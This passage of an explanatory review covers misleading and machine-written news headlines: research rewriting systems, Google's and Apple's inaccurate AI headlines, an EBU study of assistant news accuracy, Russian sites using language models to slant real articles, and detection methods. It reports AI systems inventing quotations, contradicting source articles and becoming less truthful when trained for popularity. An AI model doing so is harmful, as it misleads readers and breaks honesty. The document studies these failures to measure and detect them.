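The researchers trained the program on US news articles about five disputed subjects, including gun control and the death penalty. Five crowd workers rated each new sentence on a scale from 0 to 2. When the program had to change the frame, its most coherent version scored 1.64 for staying on topic, 1.68 for coherence and 1.60 for matching the frame. A version trained to put more weight on the frame scored 1.64 for matching it, but 1.58 for topic and 1.61 for coherence.

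These scores are probably too generous, and the researchers wonder whether the workers "were not critical enough". In a pilot test, two of the researchers had given the most coherent version an average of 0.57 for matching the economic frame, while the crowd workers gave it 1.64, although on different passages.

Nobody asked the workers whether the new sentences were true. In an article about an immigration bill, the program gave a sentence about the high but unknown cost of reform a legal frame by replacing it with a quotation from a spokesman for the bill's sponsors: "It's time for Congress to take action". The original passage contains no such statement. Chen and colleagues also report that the program made up a quotation in which "Sen. John McCain, D-N.Y." calls something a good idea. McCain was a Republican from Arizona. The researchers want software that uses such methods to mark the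 rewritten sentences, because they don't expect users to check every fact.

A headline based on the invented spokesman would match the rewritten article, just as the headline on the hoax about a 20% rise in parking fees matches the hoax's text.

### Limiting clickbait with guided decoding

Aperstein and colleagues argue that clickbait is ordinary headline writing taken too far. An ordinary headline can hold back a detail to arouse curiosity while still giving the main point, but clickbait withholds the main point so that readers have to click. They list ten techniques, each with an acceptable and an excessive version, and their system is meant to use the acceptable ones.

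The system rewrites an existing headline using FUDGE, the method that reweights each possible next word according to what the finished text is likely to be. Two classifiers guide it. If h is the headline so far and w a candidate next word, the score is

score(w) = log P(w | h) + λ₁ · E(h, w) − λ₂ · C(h, w)

P comes from the language model. E measures how well the headline shows the engaging techniques the user wants, and C estimates the probability that it is clickbait. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of E and C. Neither classifier compares the rewrite with the article or the original headline, so factual accuracy depends entirely on the language model.

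To train the classifiers, Aperstein and colleagues took neutral Reuters headlines and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each as clickbait. On test headlines made the same way, the clickbait classifier had an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random clickbait headline higher than a random neutral one.

The classifier's near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Reuters wrote all the neutral headlines and a single model wrote all the clickbait. The classifier may partly have learned to tell their styles apart. Aperstein and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a score this high on such artificial data. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would recognize clickbait written by journalists, or the subtler kind that a rewriting system might produce.

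The evidence for the rewriting itself is a table of five examples. Here are three of them.

| Original | Rewritten for engagement only | Rewritten with clickbait control |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says | What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin? | Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers? |
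| Apple case exposes ongoing government rift over encryption policy | What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy | Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets |
| Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling | Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets | Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck |

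Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the controlled headlines are engaging, more restrained and faithful to their sources. The examples don't support this very well. The controlled Lockheed Martin headline omits the size of the contract and suggests that taxpayers are paying too much. The Apple headline adds references to closed doors and secrets that aren't in the original, and the Venezuelan one leaves out the gambling. In the first two cases, the version without clickbait control is arguably more faithful.

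The paper reports no measurement of how faithful or engaging the rewritten headlines are, and leaves human evaluation to future work. Five examples are too few to show how typical these additions are.

Such hints can affect how a headline is understood. Zhou and Zhang had four Chinese language models rate the severity of events from headlines alone. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, and a positive frame lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Human readers may react more or less strongly than the models did.

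### Distortion that nobody asked for

Aperstein and colleagues at least tried to limit exaggeration. A model trained only to please an audience could become less accurate even when its instructions demand accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by having two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write social media posts about CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

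Each model wrote two posts about an article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, choosing the post each person would prefer and explaining why. El and Zou then trained the models on the more popular posts. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the resulting posts against the articles for false information.

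| Model | Before training | Trained on popular posts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.66% false | 3.97% false | 4.79% false |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.78% false | 6.64% false | 5.53% false |

Both models became more popular with the simulated audience, but the share of false posts nearly tripled for Qwen3 and fell by more than a quarter for Llama 3.1. El and Zou emphasize the increase more than the decrease. Because the two small models changed in opposite directions, the result shows that training for popularity can increase falsehood, but not that it generally does.

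One of the false posts concerned a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people, according to the article. The post gave no death toll before training, 78 after training on popular posts, and 80 after the version of training that included comments. An error like this is hard to notice without opening the article.

### Do models refuse to write false headlines?

In 2018, it would have been hard to get a machine to write readable misleading headlines. That problem was largely solved by 2020, when judges found TitleStylist's clickbait as fluent as human headlines. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, reports that many studies have since produced false texts that resemble human writing and suit different topics, languages and local contexts. Deliberate deception now depends on whether someone wants to do it and whether a safeguard stops them.

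In *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, McCutcheon and Brogly (2025) tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a personal computer, where no company monitors their use. The researchers asked each model for 1,000 outlandish fake headlines and 1,000 believable ones. The models refused only 19 of the 28,000 requests, or less than 0.1%. Ten of the 19 refusals came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and only four of the 19 were for believable headlines.

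McCutcheon and Brogly may have missed a few refusals because they counted them by searching for stock phrases. Some of their requests also described the events as fictional, and a novelist or satirist might ask for the same thing, so writing such a headline is not in itself a safety failure.

McCutcheon and Brogly tested the headlines that were meant to be believable with two classifiers they had trained on real headlines from well-rated and poorly rated news sites. One classifier rated 62% of them as low quality, and the other 75%. They conclude that the headlines did not closely resemble human ones. However, the classifiers could be unreliable on machine-written text, and no human readers took part. Some headlines do have visible flaws, such as one in which a town council imposes "statewide" water-saving measures.

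None of the models received an article. The study therefore tested whether they would invent news, not whether they would misrepresent an existing story.

A model can refuse to spread a falsehood only if it recognizes that it is false. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in a simulated social network. They told some of the models to promote made-up claims, 540 in all, by sending messages and publishing articles. The other participants were not told to favour the claims, but in the worst case 96% came to accept them. Those that accepted a claim then published articles supporting it, which the rest could find by searching.

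Refusing every request for fake news would not prevent most of the distortions in these experiments, because none of the researchers asked for a falsehood. Xu and colleagues wanted sensational headlines, Jin and colleagues attractive ones, and Aperstein and colleagues engaging ones without clickbait. An editor might just as innocently ask a model to make the parking headline shorter and punchier and get "Council raises parking fees", which omits the free Sundays. To catch that omission, a safeguard would have to compare the headline with the article.

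## Has machine-rewritten news misled readers?

Google and Apple have both displayed machine-written headlines to the public that contradicted their articles, and a Russian influence operation has used a language model to slant real news politically. The distortions seen in laboratory headline systems therefore also occur in everyday products and in propaganda. Whether these distortions changed what people believe is harder to establish. The journalists who documented the Google and Apple errors compared headlines with articles and didn't question readers. Researchers have questioned readers, but about other texts.

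Google's and Apple's errors seem to have been accidental, whereas the propagandists intended the slant. Complaints can persuade a company to withdraw a faulty feature, as they did with Apple, but are unlikely to stop a propagandist.

### Google's headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a personalized feed of articles in Google's phone app and on the home screens of many Android phones. According to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*, Google was testing AI summaries of articles there by mid-2025 and extended the test to headlines late that year. The technology site The Verge noticed the new headlines, and other sites then compared them with the originals. The examples below come from the 9to5Google article, Android Authority's *Google is replacing Discover news headlines with laughably awful AI-generated titles* (2025) and The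 Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*.

| Original headline, shortened | Google's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The Steam Machine resembles a console, but "don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | The article gave no price |
| "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | A charger with little benefit became one that does harm |
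| AMD card "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Sales at one retailer became a general lead |
| Baldur's Gate 3 players "discover how to build an army of unkillable kids" | "BG3 players exploit children" | A trick in a video game began to sound like a crime |

The headlines about the Steam Machine games computer and the Qi2 charger contradict their articles. The other two mislead mainly by omission, since AMD's card did outsell Nvidia's at that retailer and the players did exploit child characters in a game. Google's headlines were often only about four words long, which left little room for qualifications, although an accurate headline such as "Steam Machine price unknown" would also have fitted.

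In December 2025 Google told The Verge that its AI headlines were a "small UI experiment" that changed "the placement of existing headlines", but in the examples the wording itself had changed. In January 2026 Google said that the AI headlines had become a regular feature, which "performs well for user satisfaction". Its statement contained no figures on accuracy. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy because people who read only the headline are unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

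The errors continued. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes a PCMag article that appeared in Discover under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite. 9to5Google found "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" above an article that mentioned no scams and was about a customer who received a graphics card after cancelling the order. Another article, about a power bank, appeared under a headline about a different product.

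Google argues that an overview headline "reflects information across a range of sites" and does not rewrite any one article's headline. On this account, the software groups articles on the same topic, summarizes them and gives the summary a title. The title could then be right for one article in the group but wrong for the one a reader opens, so checking it against a single article would be slightly unfair. Mixing up articles might also explain the power bank.

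The layout of the feed weakens this defence. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that each of these cards shows up to three publishers' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the headline opens the AI summary, and tapping the label opens a list of articles with their own headlines. But tapping the large picture opens the first publisher's article. A reader who does that sees Google's headline followed by one publisher's text, and may well blame the publisher if the two don't match. CJR adds that the cards often link to just one story. Google disclosed that AI had generated the text and could make mistakes, but readers had to press "See more" to find the notice.

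None of these reports gives an error rate. The journalists looked for bad headlines, sometimes on their own articles, so their examples prove that Discover misrepresented articles but not how often it did so. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of cards, each checked against every article in its group.

### The test in Google Search

In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google was also replacing headlines in ordinary search results. One Verge headline said that a "cheat on everything" AI tool "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", using only words from the original but leaving out the verdict. Gruber (2026) quotes The Verge's Sean Hollister, who thought the result sounded almost like an endorsement of a product the site does not recommend.

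Google called the test small and narrow and said it had not approved a wider launch. Jungco (2026) reports in *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines* that the aim was to find text on a page that would make a title better suited to the user's query. This may explain the error, since a title matched to a search for a tool's name needs to include the name but not the reviewer's opinion. The altered headlines carried no notice of the change.

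The test probably reached only some users. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) describes a search from Germany on 22 March that showed two affected articles with their original headlines. By April, Google had told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments.

Google appears to be going further in Discover. Southern (2026), in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, found job listings in October for teams that generate AI content for the feed and recommend it to users. Later that month, links to the sources of some AI summaries in Discover stopped working. Southern (2026), in *Google: Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment*, reports that Google's Rajan Patel blamed a bug in an experiment the company had since turned off.

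The latest news is from 30 November 2026, when *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) described an internal roadmap for an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events even if nobody has written about them. The plan may never become a product. If it does, some items would have no article to check the headline against.

### Apple's notification summaries

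iPhones can condense several notifications from one app into a single sentence. In December 2024 this feature turned notifications from BBC News into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Willison (2024) gives a second example, "Netanyahu arrested", which the feature produced from a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister.

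The Netanyahu error resembles the one in the *Express* headline about air pollution, which left out "a" and "environmental". Dropping the word "warrant" turned a court's decision into an event that had not happened. According to Willison, the summaries came from a model with 3 billion parameters that ran on the phone. Because that model is very small, its mistakes are poor evidence about larger models.

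After the BBC complained, Apple first promised an update that would make clear when its software had summarized a notification, but a label would not have made the summaries more accurate. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple switched the feature off for news apps in January 2025 and described the removal as temporary. Tom's Guide's *Apple scraps Apple Intelligence news feature in wake of false headlines* adds that Apple kept the summaries for other apps and italicized them to show that a machine had written them.

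### How accurately do AI assistants report the news?

The examples from Google and Apple can't show how common such errors are. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a better source for that, though it covers a related product, chatbots that answer questions about the news by combining and rewriting what news organizations have published. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC.

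Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers on five points:

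- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it added opinions that were not in the source
- whether it gave enough context for a reader who was not an expert

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. If minor problems count too, the figure is 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
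|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raised the overall figure to 45%, from about 34% for the other three assistants together. Its problems were mainly with sources, which it often failed to link to or cited for claims they didn't contain. An answer with a bad link can still be true, so the share of answers with accuracy problems is closer than the 45% to the share that would give a reader a false belief. It was 20% overall and varied only from 18% to 22% between assistants.

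Some answers were out of date, such as those naming Francis as pope weeks after his death. Other errors came from rewriting. A BBC article quoted a trade union leader who said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" and kept the quotation marks. The meaning is similar, but she did not say those words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

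Professional journalists can pass on the same kind of error. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that the *New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him.

In its summary of the study, the EBU concludes that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The results support this for the assistants of mid-2025, with some reservations. The judges worked for organizations that compete with the assistants for audiences. They did not judge human summaries the same way, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Asking the assistants for a particular broadcaster's material may also have caused some of the sourcing problems.

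The assistants were already improving. The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and among the answers the BBC tested, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the BBC tested 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

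ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages probably overstate the errors of current assistants. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026, however. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) also reports that 10% of people in a large international survey now use chatbots for news, so even a lower error rate could affect many readers.

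### Propaganda made from real articles

In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that DCWeekly.org, which looked like an American news site, was part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and most of its articles came from other outlets. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the site because its operators had begun using a language model partway through its existence, so they could compare the site before and after the change.

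Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. From then on the articles had new wording, but Wack and colleagues could trace many of them to articles published elsewhere on the same day, because they shared facts, people, quotations and pictures. Many of the source articles came from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first reworded articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

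The operators also forgot to delete some notes that the model had added to its articles. One note describes the article above it as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump and portraying Democrats and Joe Biden negatively. Rewriting articles in this way is style transfer, with political slant as the attribute. In 2018, Chen and colleagues had struggled to flip the slant of a headline, but by 2023 a propagandist could change the slant of whole articles with a commercial model.

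When the site only copied articles, it could use only outlets that already had the slant its operators wanted. Once a model could add that slant, they could start from mainstream reporting too. They also used AI to rate each source article's importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The comparison excludes the two months before the change, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff, so the model may not account for all the growth.

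The articles' subjects also changed. Wack and colleagues used a language model to score how clearly each article mentioned certain topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but the increases remained after they adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

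They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, which they measured with entropy. A program estimated what share p of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the article's entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article on a single topic scores 0, and one divided equally between two topics scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though Wack and colleagues call it "almost twice" as high.

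More importantly, this kind of average measures how many topics each article mixes, not how many the site covers. A site with a hundred articles, each on a single different topic, would score 0. The move to more varied sources is better evidence that the coverage broadened.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. They surveyed 880 American adults, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the site on scales of 1 to 5. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but chance could explain the difference. Credibility ratings were nearly identical for the two periods.

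The operators therefore got more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of persuasiveness. With only ten articles from each period, a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. The test also compared machine-written propaganda with articles from outlets that were already partisan, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting itself changed readers' opinions. To find that out, researchers would have to show one group a Fox News article and another group the rewritten version.

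### How many people saw the propaganda?

DCWeekly's most successful story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. But the propagandists had invented that story rather than rewritten it from real news. The rewritten articles probably served mostly to make the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story.

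Similar sites appeared within months. The security company Recorded Future (2024) described a network it called CopyCop, which took real articles and added partisan bias. The network published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-generated content had received "little to no amplification on social media".

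The network kept growing anyway, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites set up between January and September 2025. Of 35 aimed at American readers, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. The operators still left the model's notes in some articles, including one at the end of a supposed exclusive about Russian plans for a large attack on Ukraine.

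Recorded Future nevertheless considers the network's impact significant, because influencers spread its invented stories, which often attract a lot of attention. The yacht case fits this pattern. There is evidence of reach for a small number of fabrications that people promoted, but very little for the thousands of rewritten articles published alongside them.

Commercial and domestic political sites can also fail to find readers. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes a site that had almost no traffic, although large companies and American political campaign groups supported it to influence public opinion. The same article reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sources, was tracking more than 3,700 AI-generated news sites by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. These counts are weak evidence of how many people read the sites.

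Ordinary AI news products reach far more people. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey in nine countries in which an average of 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. Most of those summaries may have been accurate, but any errors would reach readers without influencers spreading them.

### What do headlines and AI-written news do to readers?

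Some experiments found that misleading headlines affect readers, and others found that clickbait does not. These results are compatible because the researchers tested different kinds of text and measured different effects.

The 2014 experiments by Ecker and colleagues tested whether subtly misleading headlines affected what people later inferred. A 2020 survey experiment by Munger and colleagues found no measurable effect of clickbait on polarization or trust.

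A misleading headline such as "Council slashes parking fees" may leave a reader with a false belief about the council's decision, which they may still partly hold after reading the article. But one mistaken belief about parking is unlikely to make them dislike the other political party or stop trusting newspapers. Researchers would therefore find an effect if they asked readers what the council had decided, but probably not if they asked about polarization. The headline "You'll never guess what the council did to parking" is less likely to cause a false belief because it makes no claim about the decision.

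Experiments on AI-written propaganda measured whether people agreed with an article's main claim straight after reading it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, and Wack and colleagues later adapted their method to articles from a real campaign. Both groups concluded that AI-written propaganda can be about as persuasive as propaganda written by people. Such articles argue for a view at length, so it is not surprising that they shift opinions on that view more than a teasing headline shifts someone's politics. The experiments don't show how long the change lasts, or how many people would have read the articles without being paid to take part in a survey.

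Reach and persuasion have to be considered together. A rough estimate of the harm from a false claim is

people misled = people who see the claim × share of them who come to believe it

Here is an example with invented numbers. If a propaganda site publishes 1,000 articles, each with 10 readers, and 5% of the readers believe the false claim they read, it misleads 500 people. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles raises this to 1,200 if every new article also finds 10 new readers, but the total stays at 500 if the same readers are divided among more articles. A single false headline that a million people see in a popular app would mislead 10,000 even if only 1% believed it.

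The propagandists may therefore have caused much less harm than they intended, and a company with no wish to mislead anyone could cause more than they did. It is unknown whether this has happened, because the published reports on Google's and Apple's errors include neither of the two numbers on the right-hand side.

The formula also treats every encounter with a claim as separate, which slightly understates the effect of propaganda. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, a well-established finding that people are more likely to think a claim is true after seeing it repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts. A language model can word each copy differently, so readers may mistake one source for several. A network of little-read sites could influence someone who keeps seeing the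 same claim more than its traffic suggests.

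## Can software tell that a headline misrepresents its article?

Software can often tell when a headline contradicts its article or belongs to a different story. It is less reliable when the headline is true but omits something important. The basic method is to read the article and compare it with the headline, as journalists did with Google's and Apple's headlines. This works the same way whether an editor or a language model wrote the headline.

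### Training on articles with misplaced paragraphs

A program needs many examples of mismatched headlines to learn from, and no large public collection existed in 2018, when Yoon, Park and colleagues built one for *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*. They gathered over four million articles, nearly everything that South Korean outlets published between January 2016 and October 2017. To create mismatches, they kept each headline and inserted paragraphs from another article into the body. Unaltered articles served as the matching examples. This gave them 1.7 million articles for training, half of each kind, and another 100,000 for testing.

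The average article had about 519 words. That is long for a recurrent network, which tends to lose information from the beginning of a text. Yoon and colleagues therefore split the work between two networks:

1. The first network reads each paragraph word by word and turns it into a vector.
2. The second network reads these vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and produces a new vector for each paragraph that also reflects the paragraphs around it. The headline goes through the same process and becomes the vector u_H.
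3. The model gives each paragraph a weight according to how it relates to the headline, a technique called attention. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the paragraph vectors, u_B, represents the whole article.
4. The model compares the two vectors and calculates an incongruence score, its estimate of the probability that the headline and article don't match.

score = σ(u_Hᵀ · M · u_B + b)

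M is a grid of numbers and b is a single number, both learned in training. The function σ converts any result to a value between 0 and 1. Paragraphs averaged 62 words and articles had about eight paragraphs, so neither network had to process a long sequence.

A second version of the model compares the headline with each paragraph separately and uses the highest score for the whole article. The table shows how both versions did on the artificial test articles.

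| Method | Accuracy, whole article | AUROC, whole article | Accuracy, by paragraph | AUROC, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made similarity measures | 67.7% | 0.766 | 72.9% | 0.846 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 84.5% | 0.939 | 86.3% | 0.955 |
| Two-level network | 90.4% | 0.959 | 89.5% | 0.977 |

### What the artificial examples leave out

Because the inserted paragraphs come from another story, the model learns to detect text that doesn't belong under a headline. It would probably give "Council slashes parking fees" a low mismatch score, because every paragraph of the article is about the council and its parking fees, and the headline gets only the direction of the change wrong. It might give an accurate headline a higher score if the article ended with a paragraph on library opening hours, especially in the version that counts only the worst paragraph.

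Lee, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents* that inserting paragraphs also makes an article longer, so a model could do well on such data by judging length instead of meaning. Later datasets avoid this by swapping text between articles on similar subjects. Lee and colleagues' model reached 92.0% accuracy on a dataset that swaps whole article bodies, and 91.2% on one in which half the sentences of each altered article come from another article. These tests are harder, but the mismatches still come from mixing two stories rather than distorting one.

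Park and colleagues suggested that a program could instead create training examples by rewriting the headlines. As starting points, they named controlled generation (Hu and colleagues) and cross-alignment (Shen and colleagues). Methods that can produce misleading headlines might also help detect them. Someone would have to check the rewrites, since many would be harmless or meaningless. The detector might also learn to recognize the rewriting program's style rather than what makes a headline misleading, as may have happened with the clickbait classifier that Aperstein and colleagues trained on headlines from GPT-4o mini.

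### Incongruent headlines in real news

Yoon and colleagues also tried their model on 232,261 real articles from early 2018. They first read random samples, but found too few incongruent headlines to measure its accuracy. They then ranked the articles by the model's score and checked the top of the list. All of the first 25 had incongruent headlines, as did 82% of the first 250. These figures measure precision, the share of the model's warnings that are correct. The test couldn't measure recall, the share of all incongruent headlines that the model finds, because nobody checked the other 232,000 articles.

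When incongruent headlines are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 headline in 100 is incongruent, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. Out of 10,000 headlines, it flags 90 of the 100 incongruent ones but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. A news site could act only on the detector's highest scores, but it would then miss more incongruent headlines.

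Park and colleagues built the model into BaitWatcher, a browser extension. When a reader hovers over a headline, a server fetches the article, runs the model and returns an incongruence score. Fourteen people in their twenties tried it for half an hour, and ten said the scores affected which articles they chose. Three were drawn to flagged headlines because they wanted to know what was wrong with them. The trial was too small to show whether BaitWatcher prevents false beliefs, but it suggests that showing a score without an explanation can draw readers to flagged headlines.

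### Does the article support the headline?

A more direct check is textual entailment. An article entails a headline if one can infer from the article that the headline is true. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, had three people judge this for 1,000 headlines from Gigaword, a large archive of English news. A majority found that the article's first sentence alone supported 70.3% of the headlines, and that the full article supported 92.8%. A program that reads only the first sentence would therefore reject many headlines that the full article supports.

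Matsumaru and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether articles' first sentences support their headlines. It classified 91.7% of 179 test pairs correctly, compared with about 75% for always answering "supported". They then used it to remove unsupported headlines from the training data of a headline-writing program. The program's headlines became more truthful, with no clear change in their ROUGE scores.

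*Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes ExHalder, a similar check that Google researchers built for machine-written headlines. The team, which is not the one behind cross-alignment, trained it first on general datasets of sentence pairs with written explanations, then on headlines that people with journalism degrees had compared with their articles. ExHalder's first classifier gives a verdict and a reason. A second classifier reads that reason together with the headline and article and gives its own verdict. The system then averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

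In one example, a program had written "Cambridge university to stop online lectures" for an article about the university moving all its lectures online. ExHalder classified the headline as unsupported and identified the conflict. It also caught an error that the human raters had missed, a headline about a delayed satellite launch for an article about a delayed share sale. On 731 test headlines, about two-thirds of them supported, its accuracy was 84.5% and its recall was 67.2%, so it missed about a third of the unsupported headlines. It also raised some false alarms, in one case because it did not match "March 31" in the headline to "March end" in the article.

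Software can run a narrower check on quotations alone. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) compare a quotation in the headline with those in the article to find cases where an editor has changed the speaker's meaning by taking words out of context. The method looks for a quotation in the article with the same meaning, so a harmless change of wording does not have to count as an error.

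For the parking story, an entailment check would probably give these verdicts:

| Headline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Council slashes parking fees | Contradicted | The council raised the fees |
| Drivers hammered by soaring parking fees | Unsupported | A rise of 2% is small |
| Council raises parking fees | Supported | The council did raise them |
| Drivers forced to pay 2% more, with only Sundays free | Supported | Both facts are in the article |
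| You'll never guess what the council did to parking | Unclear | The headline makes no claim about the decision |

### Headlines that are true but incomplete

"Council raises parking fees" passes because an article that entails "A and B" also entails A alone, so cutting the second half off the accurate headline can't make it fail. These checks also learn this rule from their training data. In one of ExHalder's training pairs, a sentence about a man in a beige jacket who carries a water jug and pushes a food cart entails "A man pushes a cart."

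Every headline leaves out most of its article, so a check that rejected every omission would reject every headline. Omitting the names of the councillors who voted for the fee rise would mislead nobody, but omitting the free Sundays changes what drivers expect to pay. To distinguish these omissions, software has to determine which facts matter to readers and what readers will assume if a fact is missing.

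*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar problem with fact-checkers that translate claims into formal logic. If tariffs on France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will rise by 10%. But a reader would infer that the other countries might face a rise too, which the original statement doesn't support.

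Chan and colleagues propose that a language model should list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, so that the fact-checker can test each of them. The claim's score would be the share that passes. For "Council raises parking fees", the model might list four conclusions:

- The council has approved a rise.
- Parking will cost more on weekdays.
- Parking will cost more on Sundays.
- Everyone who parks will pay more.

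The article supports the first two and contradicts the others, so the headline would score 0.5. The proposal is plausible but untested, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model might invent conclusions that no reader would draw.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that the argument shows a real limit of these methods, but notes that they work better on arithmetic. One system, which checks financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. Such a check could catch a headline that got the 2% wrong, but not one that left out the free Sundays.

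Li and colleagues used their news previews to test a method much like the one Chan and colleagues proposed. A model describes what a reader would conclude from the headline and picture, then what a reader would conclude from the full article. If the two conclusions differ substantially, it labels the preview misleading. They used this method to train OMGuard, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL, and compared it with other models on 1,000 previews, half of them misleading.

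| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews found | Sound previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 42% | 5% |
| The same size, with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 86% | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard, 8 billion parameters | 86% | 88% | 16% |

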